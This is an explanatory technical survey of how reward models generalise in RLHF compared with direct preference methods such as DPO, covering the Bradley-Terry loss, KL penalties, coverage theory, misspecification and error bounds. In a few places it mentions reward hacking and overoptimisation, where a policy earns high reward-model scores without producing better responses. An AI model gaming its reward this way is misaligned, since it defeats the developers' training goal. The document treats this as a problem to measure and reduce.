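# How well reward models generalise, and why developers use them in RLHF

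## Reward models, direct preference methods and what generalisation means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of its responses are better. It suits qualities that people recognise easily but find hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. In the classic form, developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, train a second network, called the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year.

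Since 2023, developers have been able to use direct methods, which train the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Many developers still train reward models, and a common explanation is that reward models generalise, meaning that they give sensible scores to prompts and responses unlike any in their training data. Whether they do and whether that is why developers keep using them are separate questions, and both require some technical background.

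### The RLHF pipeline

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-word training on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, which is the language model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses for each prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

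Developers next collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a person (or another language model) marks the better one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so one prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison may hide how strongly the labeller preferred one response, and that labels from an AI judge scale well but may carry over that judge's biases.

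To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and it assumes that the chance of a labeller picking one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

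Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 in 100 labellers should pick the first response. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters, so a response that scores 7 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 3 on another.

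The reward model itself usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers add a linear layer that converts the network's final hidden state, the vector in which it encodes the whole prompt and response, into one number. This is a scalar reward model. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

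If two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they chose the other, so wrongly ranked pairs change the network's parameters most. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to go through the data only once, because more passes risk overfitting.

The final stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, state the goal as finding the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

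$$J(\pi) = \text{average reward of } \pi \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The reward is averaged over the prompt set and the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and a response is about 148 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 5 and the penalty is about half a point of reward.

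Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty is there to preserve variety in the policy's responses and to stop the policy from straying too far from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second purpose means that the standard objective already allows for reward models that generalise imperfectly. If reward models scored every possible response correctly, there would be much less risk of overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better response.

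Developers do most of the optimising with two algorithms. The first, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the expected reward from each point in a response. PPO raises the probability of a response's tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) if the response does better than predicted, and lowers it if the response does worse. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the right direction, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push it further, which keeps each update small.

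*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely, and the two average ones have no effect. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses. GRPO suits Bradley-Terry scores fairly well, since those scores are only meaningful for comparing responses to the same prompt.

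In practice, developers repeat these stages. They collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, update the reward model and train the policy again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm.

### How DPO removes the separate reward model

DPO starts from the same penalised objective. That objective has an exact solution on paper. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

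$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, so the formula does not by itself replace reinforcement learning. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

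Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ is identical in both, and so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the policy and the reference model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y_c) - r_\pi(x,y_r)\big), \quad \text{where } r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

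The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward, in place of the score. Any DPO-trained model can therefore score responses as well as write them. The score is $\beta$ times the difference between two log-probabilities, the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

The implicit rewards must differ by 1 to express the same 0.73 preference as scores of 2 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must then differ by 10, so training has to multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. This change is spread over many tokens. If it all falls on a chosen response of 200 tokens, each token has to become only about 5 per cent more likely on average.

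Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one satisfy the loss as well as +5 and −5, although in the first case the policy has become less likely to write either response. Because probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss contains no direct information about their quality.

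In theory, DPO loses no expressive power. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that its implicit reward can represent any set of preferences the Bradley-Terry model allows. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress how similar implicit and scalar reward models are. Developers can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same loss. The scalar reward model computes its score by applying a linear layer to the hidden state, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the specific tokens in the response.

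If one approach generalises better than the other, the cause must be either how training on a limited set of pairs affects the scores of everything outside that set, or what happens after that training. Standard DPO stops once it has trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses and can use prompts for which nobody collected a comparison.

### Other ways to use and produce a reward

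A reward model is useful without any reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling uses one without changing the language model's parameters. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

A generative reward model is a language model that judges by writing text, so it doesn't have to end in a linear layer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version that receives a prompt and two responses, writes a critique, and then gives a verdict. The training labels apply only to the verdict. A simpler version asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Practitioners can also prompt an off-the-shelf model to judge responses, which they call LLM-as-a-judge.

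One argument for the generative design is that it uses the network for the task it was pretrained on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the mismatch between the pretraining task and the added linear layer among the weaknesses of scalar models. Another is that a written judgement can vary in length, and so in how much computation it uses. *RRC* (2026), which presents a method for building rewards from generative reward models' rankings, found that policies improved when those models used more computation on each judgement.

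Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Scalar reward models are also called "discriminative" or "explicit", but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also classes DPO's implicit reward as "discriminative" because it produces a number and no text.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, often written for one prompt. The rubric for a medical question might include "mentions the drug interaction" and "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts". A generative reward model checks the response against each item, and the reward combines the results.

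Verifiable rewards come from a program rather than a learned model. The program runs unit tests, or compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and typically returns 1 or 0. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes "Rule" rewards, which come from checking the answer, from "Model" rewards, which come from a reward model trained on labels the rule produced. The check applies in the same way to every problem that has a reference answer, so generalisation is hardly an issue for those problems. Other tasks, such as writing a tactful reply to a grieving customer, have no such check.

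Another type, the process reward model, scores each step in a long chain of reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the complete response.

### What "generalise" can mean

Claims about generalisation often don't specify what has changed between training and use. If a reward model is trained only on pairs of answers to cookery questions in English, labelled by home cooks, at least five things could be different when it is used.

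| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts of the same kind | A cookery question much like the others, which no labeller happened to see |
| The mix of prompts (prompt shift) | Longer, vaguer questions from users of a different website |
| The responses (response shift) | The usual questions, but a later policy now writes answers twice as long |
| The task domain | Debugging a Python program |
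| The users' preferences | The same questions and answers, with professional chefs as the judges |

An ordinary held-out test measures success on unseen prompts of the same kind, which is the least demanding of the five. A change of task domain is an extreme prompt shift, but it has its own row because it may require knowledge that the preference pairs didn't cover.

Unlike prompt shift, response shift results from RLHF itself. Every update changes what the policy writes, so the responses the reward model has to score keep changing even if the prompts stay the same. *DeepSeekMath* warns that the old reward model may no longer suffice as training proceeds. Its iterative variant keeps training the reward model on the current policy's responses, with 10 per cent of older data mixed in. The KL penalty also limits response shift. It does little about prompt shift, because it keeps the policy close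 to the reference model, whose own responses to an unfamiliar prompt may be unlike anything in the preference pairs.

Responses can also shift in wording or in substance. Razin and colleagues test shifts in wording by paraphrasing or translating the responses in a preference dataset, which changes the tokens but keeps the meaning roughly the same. They test new domains separately, using mathematics and code. A reward that depends heavily on particular words could be inaccurate on the paraphrases but still accurate on the code.

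Generalising to new preferences is a different problem. If the chefs want less explanation than the home cooks did, a reward model that perfectly predicts the home cooks' preferences will misjudge what the chefs want, and more labels from home cooks will not help. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well reward models generalise across people with diverse preferences.

Much of the debate about DPO concerns out-of-preference data, a term from *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023). The term covers the policy's new responses to labelled prompts and its responses to unlabelled prompts, so it combines response shift and prompt shift.

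"Generalisation" has a further ambiguity for a DPO-trained model, since it can mean either that the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses correctly or that the policy writes good responses to unfamiliar prompts. A model can do the first well and still fail at the second. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a route through a graph visits every point once and returns to its start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, but the model produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

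### Ranking accuracy and usefulness for training

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy is easy to compute, and it matters because a reward model that ranks responses wrongly will push the policy in the wrong direction. But high accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model is useful for training.

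One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the responses that the current policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the optimiser almost no signal, if it gives nearly the same score to all the likely responses and its large gaps involve only responses that the policy almost never produces. They prove a lower bound on training time that scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes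 worked better than training on the true reward it approximated.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports the opposite fault in many popular reward models, which are oversensitive and assign different scores to equally good responses. Tests that use only pairs with a clear winner cannot detect this, but the policy can exploit it by switching to responses that score higher without being better. Grouping the scores into a few discrete levels reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure) and produced better policies. The two results are compatible, because training needs scores that differ clearly when quality differs and are equal when it does not.

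Benchmark accuracy may also mislead if the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those used in RLHF, as Razin and colleagues point out. Benchmarks use a fixed collection of prompts and responses, often from many language models. During RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts.

### The two claims

Many papers say that reward models generalise better than direct preference methods, often only in passing. *DMoERM* (2024) states that RLHF with a reward model has great advantages over DPO on out-of-preference samples. It cites Li, Xu and Yu, but they present the reward model's ability to generalise as an expectation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) makes its claim about DPO in its title. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that methods such as DPO are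 less effective in practice because they often generalise less well, especially on out-of-preference data. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) states that many leading proprietary models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, use reward-based methods.

These remarks contain two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a separate reward model generalises beyond its preference pairs, and does so better than a direct method trained on the same pairs, so that the policy ends up better on prompts and responses that no labeller judged. Experiments can test this for each kind of shift. The second is that industry keeps using reward models for this reason. Supporting that claim requires evidence that developers use separate reward models, and that they do so because of generalisation rather than cost, convenience or habit.

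## Theory and simulations: when a separate reward model should help

Theoretical comparisons of RLHF and DPO mostly concern problems small enough to analyse exactly. No theorem can show that a particular reward model will score unfamiliar responses well, but the theory identifies conditions under which a separate reward model should produce a better policy than DPO would from the same preference pairs. Some of those conditions have little to do with generalisation.

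### The out-of-preference argument

Li and colleagues, the source of the term "out-of-preference data", study a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the policy sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward. The state stands for a prompt and the action for a whole response. Because the researchers choose the true reward, they can measure exactly how much of it a trained policy misses.

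They compare three methods, all of which start from the same preference pairs:

- DPO trains the policy on the labelled prompts and the two responses in each pair, and on nothing else.
- Reward-model-based policy optimisation (RMB-PO) fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy on the same prompts. The reward model scores new responses that the policy writes, and the responses in the pairs play no further part.
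- RMB-PO+ does the same with a separate, usually larger, set of prompts that nobody has labelled.

According to Li and colleagues, InstructGPT and Llama 2 used RMB-PO+. Unlabelled prompts are easy to get. For example, the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million of them from real users.

Every method is meant to maximise the average true reward over all prompts and the responses the policy would give to them. None can compute that average exactly, so each estimates it, and Li and colleagues identify three errors in these estimates. Reward error is the difference between the learned reward and the true one. Response-sampling error comes from using a few responses to represent all those the policy might write. Prompt-sampling error comes from having a finite set of prompts. DPO has all three errors. RMB-PO can make the response-sampling error as small as the computing budget allows, because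 the policy can always generate more responses. RMB-PO+ also reduces the prompt-sampling error, and neither method needs additional labels.

Their Proposition 1 turns this into a bound, for the simplified case without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest reward error on any prompt and response:

$$\varepsilon_r = \sup_{x,y}\,\lvert \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\rvert$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ is the true one. A policy's average reward over the sampled prompts can differ from its average over all prompts. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be the largest such difference for any policy and any reward function with values between 0 and 1.

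The proof works by substitution. RMB-PO picks the policy with the highest learned reward on the sampled prompts. For any policy, replacing the learned reward with the true one changes that average by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and replacing the sampled prompts with all prompts changes it by at most $\varepsilon_s$. The trained policy does at least as well as the best possible policy on the training objective. The best policy can therefore be ahead in truth only by what these two substitutions can hide, counted once for each of the two policies:

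$$\text{optimality gap} \;\le\; 2\,(\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_s)$$

The optimality gap is how much less true reward the trained policy earns, on average, than the best policy. DPO's bound on this gap has an extra term for response-sampling error. RMB-PO+ has a smaller $\varepsilon_s$ because it uses more prompts.

Li and colleagues then measured the gap (lower is better) in simulations. In the linear bandit, the reward model and the policy use fixed features, which are numerical descriptions of each prompt and response. In the neural bandit, both are neural networks.

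| Simulation | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 pairs, policy and reward model share features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| Linear, 20 pairs, mismatched features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |
| Neural, 50 pairs | 0.4353 | 0.323 | 0.1967 to 0.1855 |

The order is the same each time. The shared-feature row is the most informative, because its reward model has no better representation of the problem than the policy does. In the linear bandits, more than 80 per cent of the improvement came from scoring the policy's own responses to prompts that already had labels, and little came from new prompts, but in the neural bandit new prompts accounted for slightly more than half.

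These results give little evidence about the kinds of generalisation that people usually have in mind. The simulations use no language models, the new prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and the task never changes. A deeper limitation is that the bounds take $\varepsilon_r$, the reward model's worst error anywhere, as given, although people disagree about whether reward models stay accurate on strange responses. If the reward model is badly wrong about a few such responses, $\varepsilon_r$ is large and all three bounds are useless.

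Li and colleagues also point to a precedent in imitation learning, where a system learns from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly, whereas adversarial imitation learning infers a reward and then optimises it in situations outside the demonstrations. Xu and others had already proved that the adversarial approach can do better. The parallel with DPO and RLHF is suggestive but incomplete, because an imitation learner that acts in its environment gets information about which situations its mistakes lead to, and a language model gets nothing comparable from appending a word to its own text.

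The bandit results support only the claim that, if the reward model is accurate enough, it helps to apply it to more responses, and sometimes to more prompts from the same source. Later papers, including *DMoERM*, have cited these results for stronger claims.

### Why the same labels might be expected to give the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theoretical objection to using a separate reward model. This model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that the reward model can lose information contained in those pairs but cannot add any. Sampling new responses from the policy adds none either, because no person judges them.

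They prove that the objection holds when the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express exactly the same set of scoring functions and training always finds the exact optimum. In that case, RLHF and DPO end with the same policy, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or what they cover. Both methods find the scoring function that makes the observed labels most probable, whether it is written as a score or as log-probabilities. Reinforcement learning then only converts the score into a policy. When the objective includes a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the resulting policy.

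This theorem implies that DPO and RMB-PO would have performed equally well in the shared-feature bandit if both had optimised fully under the same KL penalty. They did not, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed, and exact optimisation is a likely one.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the tie holds in real training and found that it did not. They trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that a difference between optimisers could not explain the result. Offline DPO trained on the human preference pairs. In online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the DPO loss was applied to the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human pairs. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate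 was about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether they used the full preference dataset or only fractions of it. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

One of their tests is directly relevant to RMB-PO+. Adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning dataset nearly tripled the online training set but hardly changed the win rate. This is consistent with the neural bandit result if prompt-sampling error is large with 50 labelled pairs but already small in a large summarisation dataset. In that case, new prompts of the same kind would mainly help developers who have few labelled prompts.

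Something other than extra prompts must explain the advantage. Theorists have proposed three explanations: the KL penalty, the limits of what each model can represent, and the possibility that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

### Data coverage and the KL penalty

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain the gap through coverage, which measures how well the training responses represent the responses a policy might write. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference model, so the coverage constant is the largest value of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Global coverage bounds this ratio by $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. Local coverage bounds it by $C_{\text{KL}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so $C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$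 and may be far smaller.

Global coverage is a severe requirement for language models. If a policy always writes the same 100-token response, and the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.1, the policy is $10^{100}$ times as likely as the reference model to write that response.

Song and colleagues grant both methods the same accuracy on the reference model's own responses, with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ in the reward. Up to constant factors, they prove these limits on how far each trained policy falls short of the best one:

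$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

They also prove that without global coverage DPO can fail completely. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are each 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to the third response. This does not affect the DPO loss, because the third response is in no preference pair, but it makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

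RLHF avoids this outcome because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy. If the policy starts to produce the third response, the penalty rises at once. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If every learned score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward by moving away from the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$.

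The theorem depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. If the reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high score, RLHF would fail on the same counterexample. Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. The theorem does not assume that the reward model scores unfamiliar responses correctly, so on this account RLHF can beat DPO even with a reward model that generalises poorly, as long as the scores are bounded and the policy stays near the reference.

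One way to test this is to give DPO the penalty without the reward model. Song and colleagues did this with HyPO, an algorithm that combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty on the policy's own responses. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4 per cent with DPO to 50.5 per cent with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than online RLHF. Song and colleagues say one possible reason is that the learned reward function generalises better.

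Coverage therefore probably explains only part of the gap, and Swamy and colleagues give further reasons to think so. SimPO, a direct method with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference model, does well on several benchmarks, and their own online and offline runs differed even though they used the same regulariser. The theory also guarantees less than it first appears to, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have an enormous coverage ratio. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.1, that response can be $e^{50}$ times as likely as under the reference model while contributing only 5 to the KL divergence.

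DPO can sometimes generalise despite poor coverage. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO raises the probability of the best response, which appears in no preference pair, without raising the probability of any response in the data. This works because the rewards and the policy both depend linearly on the same features, and the labelled responses are enough to determine the value of each feature. Without shared features, DPO can shift probability from the labelled responses to bad ones.

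### What each model can represent

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same things. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study the case where they differ in size. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on $d_P$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, and excluding the error introduced by the KL penalty itself, RLHF's error is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO's is of order $d_P/(\beta n)$.

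DPO's error falls faster as data accumulate, but it grows as $\beta$ shrinks, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. The $\beta$ that best balances these effects gives DPO an error of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Which method has the smaller error then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. With a million pairs, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the errors are about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues think the reward and policy dimensions may be similar when a response counts as a single decision, and that the reward is more likely to be simpler in problems with many steps.

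Their result reverses if the true reward is not linear. RLHF then has an additional error that more data cannot remove, of up to twice the mismatch between the true reward and its best linear approximation. DPO can shrink the corresponding error by adjusting $\beta$ if its policy class is rich enough.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a paper accepted at the ICML conference in 2026, drop the requirement of linearity and go through the combinations systematically. A model class is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they prove the following:

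| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available to the network; DPO can do worse, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
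| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF has the correct reward and searches for the available policy with the highest average reward. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. These can be different policies, so DPO may use its capacity to match preferences that hardly affect the average reward. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, and DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

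Online DPO means something different in Shi and colleagues' theory than in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. In the theory, it receives true preference labels for the current policy's responses. These labels contain information that no reward model trained on old pairs could supply, which helps to explain how online DPO can beat both of the other methods.

It is debatable which row describes practice. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, so the best policy has to reflect, at every token, the rewards of all the ways the response might continue. But the two are not always the same size. InstructGPT paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion, which could make the reward model the weaker of the two.

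Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF outperformed DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was weakened, while DPO did better when the reward model was weakened and the policy was not. The results confirm that the mechanisms can operate, but because the models were small and artificially weakened, they give little idea of how large the effects would be in a current system.

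### Judging as an easier problem than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that, in many problems, checking a solution is easier than producing one. This explanation applies even when the two networks are equally expressive. In their example of a maze, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction, which takes far more examples to learn.

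Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis needs two assumptions. The true reward must be a simpler function than the best policy, and the network must need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even if it can represent both. Under those assumptions, fitting a reward model narrows the search to simple rewards, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for one of them. DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF finds the best-fitting policy within the narrower set, provided that the reinforcement learning stage loses nothing.

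DPO also learns a reward, since its policy defines one, but Swamy and colleagues argue that this reward is in a form that is hard to learn. The log-probability of a token reflects the value of everything that could follow it, and computing that value from a simple reward means solving the reinforcement learning problem. DPO has to learn the solution to that problem directly from the preference pairs.

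Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a task where each response has two tokens. The first token's contribution to the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO has to learn a value for the first token that also accounts for the second, and that value can depend on all $d$ features. They show that, with $n$ pairs, the squared error of the learned reward is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for a separate reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. For example, if $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 5{,}000$, these bounds are about 0.14 and 2, ignoring constants.

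The advantage depends on having limited data. DPO's lower limit falls faster as $n$ grows, and in this example the two formulas cross at about 1.1 million pairs. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer separates the methods. The proof also assumes that the reward model's training method favours sparse solutions, which the standard loss does not, and that the part of the reward concerning the second token is fixed. In a less artificial test, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 safety and quality comparisons. The separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

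Swamy and colleagues predicted from their hypothesis that online training would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than writing. To test this, they first shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by about 1 percentage point at most. They also made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that compares the order of words in a summary with that in a human-written reference. A judge then needs to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. In this test, online DPO gave no improvement. However, a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

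They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. One would expect this if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

The same experiments address the claim that reward models generalise better. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers built from the same language model: a scalar reward model, the total log-probability of a response under a policy trained without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs similar to the training data, the scalar model did best and the implicit reward worst. They then used each scorer for best-of-n sampling on summaries from the fine-tuned and DPO-trained policies, which differ from those in the human preference data. As n grew, the scorers ranked in exactly the same order as on the held-out pairs. The scalar model's advantage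 on unfamiliar summaries may therefore come from the advantage it already had on familiar ones, rather than from a special ability to generalise.

Swamy and colleagues fairly describe their hypothesis as the one they failed to refute. They predict that the gap between the methods would disappear with unlimited data, but in their experiments it stayed roughly constant as they added pairs, so they have to suppose that the dataset was still too small. Razin and colleagues' graph experiment is also evidence against the step from "hard to write" to "hard for DPO to judge", because a DPO-trained model learned to rank routes almost perfectly without learning to produce any.

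### Error bounds with reward shift

Work from 2026 addresses the narrower question of how well the results of RLHF on a finite training set generalise to new prompts. It does not cover DPO.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), a different group from Li, Xu and Yu, prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many prompts. They assume that the reward is linear in a fixed set of features, and that the prompts cover more of the feature space as $n$ grows. Gradient ascent with $T$ steps adds an error of order $T^{-1/4}$.

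They also assume that the true reward is available during training, so the theorem covers only error from sampling prompts, not error in the reward model. It describes training with verifiable rewards better than it describes training with a learned reward model, although real verifiable rewards need not be linear.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the missing error back. They bound the difference between the objective as measured with the learned reward on a finite sample and its true value over all prompts. The bound has three parts. The sampling part shrinks with more prompts and more responses per prompt. A second part arises because developers often clip extreme log-ratios when they estimate the KL penalty, and it persists however large the sample is. The third part is the reward shift error, which is at most

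$$C \cdot \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of data it learned from, and $C$ measures how far the current prompts and responses have moved from that data. To calculate $C$, one divides the current probability of each prompt-response pair by its probability in the reward model's training data, squares these ratios, averages them over the training data and takes the square root. If nothing has moved, $C$ is 1.

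This improves on Proposition 1 of Li, Xu and Yu because the reward model only has to be accurate on average over its training distribution, rather than everywhere. The bound then grows with distance from that distribution.

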